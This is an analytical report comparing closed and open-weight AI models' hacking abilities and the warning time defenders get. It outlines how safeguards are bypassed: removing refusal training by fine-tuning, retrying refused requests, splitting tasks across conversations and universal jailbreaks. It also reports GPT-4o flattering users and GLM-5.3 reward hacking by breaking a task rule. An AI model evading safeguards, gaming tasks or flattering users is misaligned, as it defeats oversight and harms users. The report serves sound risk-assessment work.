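# When a dangerous AI capability counts as having arrived: guarded closed models, open-weight models and the warning time between them

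## What "arrival" can mean, and what safeguards change

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and they determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to an online service run by the developer or an approved partner and receive only the answers. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known examples come from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Z.AI (the GLM models). People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in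 *Beyond the Binary*, consider that label too generous because many developers withhold the training data or code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can add skills or remove habits such as refusing harmful requests.

A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and safety researchers can study the model's inner workings. The concern is with abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The most capable models have so far been closed, and open-weight models have reached similar ability some months later. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that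 tests advanced models, calls those months "preparation time" for defenders. How many months defenders get depends on when the ability is said to have arrived, and safeguards make that date hard to determine.

### Five safeguards, and what is left of them after release

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are built into the model's weights, and others work only while the developer controls the service through which people use the model.

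Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones, and this refusal training is part of the weights, so every copy has it. An owner who wants to remove it can soon do so, because refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, as the explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* points out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples removed the refusal training. The model itself will write such examples if prompted in the right way. Most misusers can skip this work. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI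 Model Risk Management*. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Classifiers are separate programs that check whether the user's request (an input classifier) or the model's answer (an output classifier) is dangerous. The service can then block the exchange or divert it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to divert certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry automatically to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Few users notice, since at least 95% of sessions in early use never triggered the switch, according to SecurityWeek. These safeguards work only if the classifier runs between the user and the model on a computer that the user does not control. A developer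 can publish a classifier with open weights, and a company that builds a product on them may find it useful, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave the classifier switched off.

Account monitoring allows a provider to find patterns across many requests and ban the customers behind them. It can catch misuse that a classifier misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a technique in which a misuser splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations. No single question reveals the purpose, but the account's history might. Once a copy runs on someone's own machine, the developer can't see the requests and has no account to close. Some forensic methods still work, such as watermarks hidden in the weights or tests of which model a copy descends from. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, UK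 AISI compares these methods to fingerprinting, because they are useful to investigators but can be evaded with some effort.

Vetted access means the provider checks who a customer is and gives approved customers more than the public gets. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, verified defenders using GPT-5.5 meet fewer refusals when they analyse malware or look for vulnerabilities, but requests for help with stealing credentials stay blocked. Anthropic went further and made two products from one underlying model. Fable 5 has the full safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which goes to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has some of them lifted. The developer of an open-weight model can also vet people, but only before it publishes the weights. Z.AI let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before releasing it. After publication, as Tse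 and colleagues point out, a developer cannot admit some users and keep out others.

As a last resort, a developer can withdraw a closed model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have recalled. Withdrawal can also be temporary. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service in 2026 after reviewing, with the US government, a report about what one user technique had elicited from the model. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model is to stop the downloads. UK AISI thinks this can still slow the model's spread, though it doesn't affect copies people already have.

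Of these five safeguards, only refusal training remains after the weights are released, and only until somebody removes it. A sturdier defence has to come earlier, when the developer chooses the training data. If a model never reads the dangerous material, fine-tuning has less to bring back. In joint experiments with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found that filtering the data was more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. The filtered models scored well below unfiltered ones on questions about biological risk, even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant documents. However, the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found through a search tool. It is less clear whether filtering would work for hacking, because attackers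 and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

### Three abilities behind one score

A test of a dangerous ability usually produces a single number, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. That number can represent three different things.

A test result may describe what the model can do with its safeguards off. Testers often want to measure this, and developers sometimes give them a safeguards-off version of a closed model, which runs without its refusals and filters. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through better tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training. For example, UK AISI believes its own figures for open-weight models are probably a little low, because it did not tune its set-up to them. Developers compare such results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which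 they, or a government, say stronger precautions are needed.

An ordinary user may get far less capability than a model's test scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its risk framework. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking skill. But at launch OpenAI limited the model to defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, and blocked it from creating exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. Someone who read only the scores would wrongly conclude that a critical ability had reached the public that day.

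A determined misuser can get a level of capability somewhere in between. No single figure can describe it because it depends on jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests so that the safeguards fail. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Some systems took much more effort than others, usually because the company had spent more on its defences. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of trying produced no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. The two findings are compatible, because an unsuccessful search shows that a jailbreak is hard for those searchers to find, and a better-funded group, or the same group a few months later, may still find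 one. Some gaps in the safeguards also give a misuser little extra capability. When Anthropic examined the report about Fable 5, it found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

With open weights, the gaps between the three abilities shrink. Tse and colleagues argue that testers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning, which may be more than the original could do. They sort possible users into four types: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's own. Only one of the more capable groups has to do the difficult work, since it can post the altered model for everyone else to download. They therefore conclude that a given level of ability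 should count as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one, and that capability thresholds for open weights may need to be lower.

The argument is persuasive as long as the safeguards on closed models hold. The difference between closed and open-weight models shrinks where those safeguards are weak, or where a provider lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its service. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of models whose weights never left the company.

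### Seven dates on which an ability might arrive

An ability can arrive several times because different people get different things from the same model. The table below lists, in a plausible order, seven events that could count as arrival. The dates are invented and assume that a closed model and a later open-weight model reach the same score on the same hacking test.

| Event | Who can use the ability from then on | Invented date |
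|---|---|---|
| First internal use of the closed model | The developer's own staff | 1 January |
| Limited release | Selected organisations | 1 April |
| Public release under safeguards | Anyone, for requests that the safeguards let through | 1 September |
| First serious misuse | At least one group that has got round the safeguards | 1 October |
| Launch of the open-weight model's online service | That developer's customers, under whatever controls it applies | 15 October |
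| Weights date | Anyone with the hardware and the skill, without controls | 1 November |
| Cheap enough for many to run | Anyone with a modest budget | 1 February |

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model before any release, or without one. Outsiders may not hear about it, but sometimes they do. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. The public therefore knew about the ability before they could use any of it.

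The date of first serious misuse is the least certain of the seven. A provider that monitors its accounts has some chance of noticing an attack and dating it. If the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no record of what they did, and the date may never be known.

An open-weight model often has two launch dates. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot opened its online service for that model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days the model was, in practice, closed. The developer's control ends on the weights date, the day people can first download the weights.

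Even then most people cannot run a model of this size at home. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices for their own services. Someone who wants to misuse a model privately has to buy or rent suitable hardware, so an ability may not become cheap for criminals at the same time as it does for defenders.

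### The lag and the warning window

Most published comparisons reduce all this to a single quantity, the lag. For a score s on some test, it is

lag(s) = T_open(s) − T_closed(s)

where T_closed(s) is the day on which a closed model first reached that score, and T_open(s) is the day on which an open-weight model first did. The formula leaves open what "reached" means. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the release of the first publicly available closed model with the score to the weights date of the open-weight one. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index of ability, that gives 64 days. Had he counted to the launch of Kimi's online service, the answer would have been 52. It would have been longer than 64 if a laboratory had reached the same score earlier with a private model, a possibility that Raschka himself mentions.

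In the invented timeline, the open-weight model trails the closed one by two months if the count starts at the closed model's public release on 1 September and ends at the weights date on 1 November. If the count starts at first internal use on 1 January, the lag is ten months. Both counts are correct. The two-month figure suits a customer who wants to know when a free alternative will be available. The ten-month figure measures the developer's technical lead, though for the first three months nobody outside the company knew that there was anything to prepare for.

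Defenders need a third quantity, the warning window. It runs from the day outsiders learn that a capability exists to the day people who would misuse it can use it without effective safeguards. Suppose the developer describes the model's hacking ability when it makes the limited release on 1 April. The window then opens that day, five months before the public release from which the usual lag would start. Its closing date depends on the threat. If the concern is an attack on even one victim, it closes on 1 October, when a capable group gets past the closed model's safeguards. If the concern is free access for any skilled team, it closes on 1 November, after seven months. If the concern is large numbers of less skilled attackers, it stays open until February, ten months after it opened.

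None of these dates is known in advance. On 1 April the defenders have only the lags of earlier models to go by, and those may have been measured between different dates from the ones that matter to them. Two questions therefore need answers from real cases. The first is which pair of dates measures the warning that defenders get. The second is whether the models that laboratories use or share before public release make their true lead longer than public comparisons show.

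## How the lag is measured: general indexes and government cyber tests

To measure a lag, researchers score an open-weight model on a test and then look back for the first closed model that did as well. They have to decide which test to use, how close two scores must be to count as equal, which closed models to include, and which day counts as the open-weight model's release. Estimates of the lag for 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten, and much of the spread comes from these choices.

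### Three counts for one model

Raschka took his scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched in October 2026. The company also publishes an Intelligence Index, but the tests in that index change between versions, so old and new scores are hard to compare. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that level, and Raschka's day counts imply that it was released on 1 September. The length of the lag from that date depends on which end date is used.

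| Count stops on | What that day marks | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot opens its online service | 52 |
| 4 November | Anyone can download the weights | 64 |
| 3 December | Raschka makes his comparison | 93 |

The first two counts differ by the twelve days in which Moonshot still controlled access to the model. The 93-day figure instead measures how old the best downloadable ability was on 3 December, which is the day Raschka wrote and not the date of any change to Kimi K3.1 Pro. That age grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

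All three counts can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had reached that score, so its lag was not yet known. Defenders would most like to know that lag, but they can only assume it will resemble earlier ones, which vary a good deal. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights were released, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175.

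### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI, a research group, averages over many models to reduce the effect of any one well-timed release. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. In October 2025 Epoch compared the best closed score so far with the best open-weight score so far, tracking both over time. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch's headline gives as three. On a given day, the best closed model led by an average of 7 points, about the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Some individual lags were far from the average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1 405B for a time scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

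In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the measurement and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The extra month is weak evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind, because Epoch had changed the calculation. The October figure is the average time open-weight models took to match each score, much like Raschka's 64 days. For the May figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and measured how long ago the best closed model had been no better. The average of those daily lags includes the time spent waiting for the next open-weight release, as Raschka's 93 days do.

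The measured lag depends even more on the rule for calling two models equal. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns. A model could therefore trail in 95% of the reruns and still count as having caught up. This rule gave a lag of four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the same data gave six months.

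Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a separate index for hacking, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months on the general index, though the two figures cover different models and different parts of the year. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a similar lag outside hacking, about seven months on a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photographs.

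All these lags are measured to the release of a model's weights, but few people own the hardware to run the largest models. According to text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Epoch found in August 2025 that an enthusiast with a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models at home that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The tests covered science questions, general knowledge and users' preferences between chatbots, but none specifically tested hacking. The finding still comes closest to measuring the last date on the earlier timeline, when an ability becomes cheap enough for many people to run.

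### UK AISI's hacking tests

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability directly. In July 2026 it compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released over the previous year. One part of the test had 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, taking a program apart to see how it works, attacking a website or breaking encryption. UK AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 as requiring one to three years in the field, 19 as requiring three to ten years, and 8 as requiring more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

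UK AISI used 70 tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November, a lag of five months. The same closed models were still the closest matches when UK AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

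The other part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has a foothold must carry out 32 steps in sequence, across about 20 machines, to complete the attack. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so its average result matched that of Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was released.

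UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months. UK AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long task. The networks also lack defenders, security tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm, so success on one does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

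UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, and it concludes that the gap has since narrowed. The comparison is fair, but limited, because the same institute ran both rounds of tests. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. It was still unknown how long open-weight models would take to repeat those jumps, and UK AISI says its result does not predict this. Epoch's later figure of six to seven months does not support the idea that the gap kept narrowing, though it comes from different tests.

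Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45 to 1. These figures again rest on advertised prices, and UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. A lag based on scores does not reflect these cost differences. By the time an open-weight model matches an older closed model's score, an attacker may be able to afford dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with the closed model.

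### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. It combines results from several benchmarks with a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model completes the task is

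p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates both values by finding the best fit to the results of all the models on all the tasks, so a strong result on hard tasks raises a model's estimated ability even if some other models were never tested on them. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that completes a task half the time would complete it ten times out of eleven if it scored 400 points higher.

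CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. UK AISI found the same match on its short tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability closest to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 was thus further behind in general ability than in hacking, whereas Epoch's indexes suggest the reverse for 2026 as a whole. Adding or subtracting a month or two is therefore not a safe way to convert a general lag into a hacking lag.

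CAISI also ran newer closed models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public): build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (public): solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
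| PortBench (private): rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public): fix reported software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

GLM-5.2 trailed all three closed models by a wide margin on both hacking tests. The ranking among the closed models depended on the task. Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits, but GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, scored highest on the puzzles.

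Kimi K3 came a month later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier run had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points on this benchmark means little. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

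Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest closed models in earlier testing. Whether an open-weight model had reached this ability in July 2026 depends on whether the standard is one success or reliable success. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can run the model privately as often as the hardware allows. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

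UK AISI and CAISI give no lag in months for Kimi K3. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. The timing was better than for GLM-5.2, though. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after Z.AI published the weights on 16 June. Moonshot opened Kimi K3's online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The first version of the joint assessment appeared on 23 July, so defenders had an official measurement four days before that deadline.

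### Private tests give a longer lag

Once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. A private test makes both much harder. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones, so its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

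In 2026, analysts compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score. The lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Some of that difference may come from how the models were tested. To keep private questions from the Chinese developers of open-weight models, testers often run the models through other hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

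CAISI's scores fit the same pattern. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Z.AI had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below even Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions could not have leaked.

A harder test can also spread models out, whether or not it is private. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026, it moved 60% of the index to private tests or withheld answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. The company also dropped questions that the leading models already answered reliably, and the widest gaps came on two tests that it doesn't describe as private: HLE-Diamond,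 a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, open or closed.

The 12-point gap also depends on when a model counts as open-weight. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model on 27 October, eight days before anyone could download it. The best models whose weights were already public were 26 points behind the leader.

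No comparison of private and public lags on this scale exists for hacking. For GLM-5.2, UK AISI measured a lag of four months on its own tasks, and CAISI measured the same lag on largely public benchmarks. This agreement suggests that tuning raised the model's hacking scores less than its coding scores, though a single model is weak evidence for a general rule.

### What equal scores leave out

These comparisons measure models' abilities without accounting for who can use them. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. Suppose a closed model reaches some score in February and an open-weight model matches it in June. A criminal who can't get past the closed model's safeguards gains nothing in February and gets the full ability in June. The four-month lag correctly describes the developers' relative progress, but for the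 criminal the ability goes from unavailable to unrestricted in one day. A defender with approved access to the closed model can work with it during those four months.

The scores of open-weight models are also likely to be too low, because testers do not try everything that an owner of the weights could. CAISI did not remove the models' trained-in refusals or test copies from which others had removed them. UK AISI did no special tuning. Even small changes can raise scores, as GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% higher when CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics problems.

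Token budgets can matter far more. Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by how many hours a human would need for the tasks a model can handle. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million. That 3.4-fold gain is nearly two doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 5.7 months. The lag that Lyptus found between open and closed models was only 5.7 months. Giving two models the same budget, as UK AISI did, removes the crudest error. But a patient attacker can later give an open-weight model more tokens than any tester did, which raises its usable ability without a new release.

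Measurements of the lag may leave out models that the public cannot use. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so he does not measure the lag from a limited release. Epoch AI's general index can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models. CAISI did include one such model, Mythos Preview, in its tests of GLM-5.2. This widened the gap in points between GLM-5.2 and the best model but did not change the lag in months, because the model GLM-5.2 matched, Opus 4.6, was already on general release.

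Such omissions begin to affect the measured lag once an open-weight model approaches the level of a withheld one, as GLM-5.3 did in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview on its ability to build complete exploits unaided. If limited releases count, the lag would start in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. If only public models count, it would start no earlier than June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public with safeguards.

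## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: one capability followed from limited release to public weights

An average lag does not show when a particular danger reached the public. The dates are fairly complete for one dangerous ability, building a working exploit from start to finish without human help. To exploit a flaw in a program, an attacker has to work out how to trigger it, use it to gain some control over the program and get past the protections around it, which often means combining several flaws. Few people can do this, and according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the shortage of such expertise used to be the main limit on attacks against flaws that developers had fixed but users had not yet patched.

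Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. Less than five months after the announcement, anyone could download Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well on several tests.

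### 143 days from announcement to download

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | −42 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected defenders | 0 |
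| 14 August | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and publishes its scores | 129 |
| 28 August | Z.AI publishes the weights | 143 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | 163 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment | 175 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives the February date, when staff began using the model after a 24-hour review of whether it behaved as intended. The interval from that day to the release of GLM-5.3's weights is 185 days, or about six months. The extra 42 days added nothing to the warning, because Anthropic had not yet announced what the model could do. They are also only a rough guide to Anthropic's technical lead, because the early version may have been weaker than the one it announced, and a like-for-like comparison would need the date Z.AI's staff first used GLM-5.3.

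The 143 days from announcement to weights are the closest measure of the warning window, provided that nobody with bad intentions got past a closed model's safeguards first. A few weeks after UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was available to the public under safeguards, which gave attackers a chance to try to get past them. Fable 5 followed in June, two to three months before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore could not have kept the ability rare for long.

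Defenders who ignored the capability until an open-weight model appeared had 14 days of warning. Those who waited for a government to confirm Z.AI's scores had none, because CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights were released.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), part of a government information technology agency, was later still. On 2 October it reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That was a fair description of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it had tested, but GLM-5.3 had by then been available to download for 35 days. Japan AISI recognised that the gap might have closed and published new results on 30 October.

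### How closely the two models match

Anthropic compared the two models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that CAISI also uses. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. If the attempts were independent and the models equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about half the time. The same data would also fit a lead for Mythos Preview of up to about six percentage points, which would be substantial at these success rates. The models are therefore close on this test, but one may be somewhat better.

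Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and Z.AI is a competitor, so outside results matter. Japan AISI gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each of the 41 tasks. The scoring tool runs the model's submission and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves, so a model gets no credit for just describing a plausible attack. The highest of the five levels of success covers running any code the attacker chooses, or controlling which instruction the target program carries out next.

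| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest level | Tasks at the third level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice in seven of its eight best tasks. In July, CAISI had found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model it had tested for hacking, did this in none of the 41 tasks. The difference between the two models is larger than their average scores suggest, because an exploit that stops one level short may be of little use to an attacker. Opus 4.8 may deserve a somewhat higher score than the table gives it, since CAISI had measured it at 38.1%, or about 6.1 points. That would still be well below GLM-5.3's score.

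Japan AISI did not test Mythos Preview. CAISI tested both models, giving Mythos Preview 57.2% and later giving GLM-5.3 61%, or about 9.8 points. The GLM-5.3 score counts only the best of three attempts at each task, as 日本時事新聞 notes. Counting only the best attempt raises a score, so the two percentages put GLM-5.3 ahead only if CAISI scored Mythos Preview in the same way. Z.AI's own figure for GLM-5.3, 54.4% or about 8.7 points, lies between the Japan AISI and CAISI results, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated this score.

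Japan AISI nearly reached the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in its first run, far below the 2.80 the institute had measured for GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the new model had never sent anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that governed how their software handled the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and GLM-5.3's average rose almost fourteenfold, while GLM-5.2 gained only about half a point. Because the testers changed all three settings at once, they can't tell which one mattered most.

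Both runs used the same weights. A tester who had stopped after the first would have reported that the open-weight lag was growing, even though anyone with a better set-up could already build exploits with the model. Elicitation can therefore shift when an ability seems to arrive by a whole model generation. Japan AISI warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, because attackers can choose their own tools and instructions.

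### Skill or memory?

All 41 ExploitBench flaws are public, and so are many of the fixes and analyses. GLM-5.3's training data may have included some of that material. Japan AISI could not tell from the scores alone whether the model had worked out an exploit or reproduced one from its training data.

Irregular, a security research company, found direct evidence that GLM-5.3 draws on memory when it looks for software flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. Sometimes the remembered code supplied an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. No rule forbade this in those tests,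 but in separate tests Irregular did forbid the model to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the result that earns credit by breaking the rules of the task.

Irregular has also seen closed models draw on remembered code, so the finding alone does not mean that GLM-5.3 only appears to match Mythos Preview. It does make high scores on tests built from public code weaker evidence that a model can find new flaws. The distinction matters less to an attacker whose target is unpatched, since a remembered exploit works as well there as an original one.

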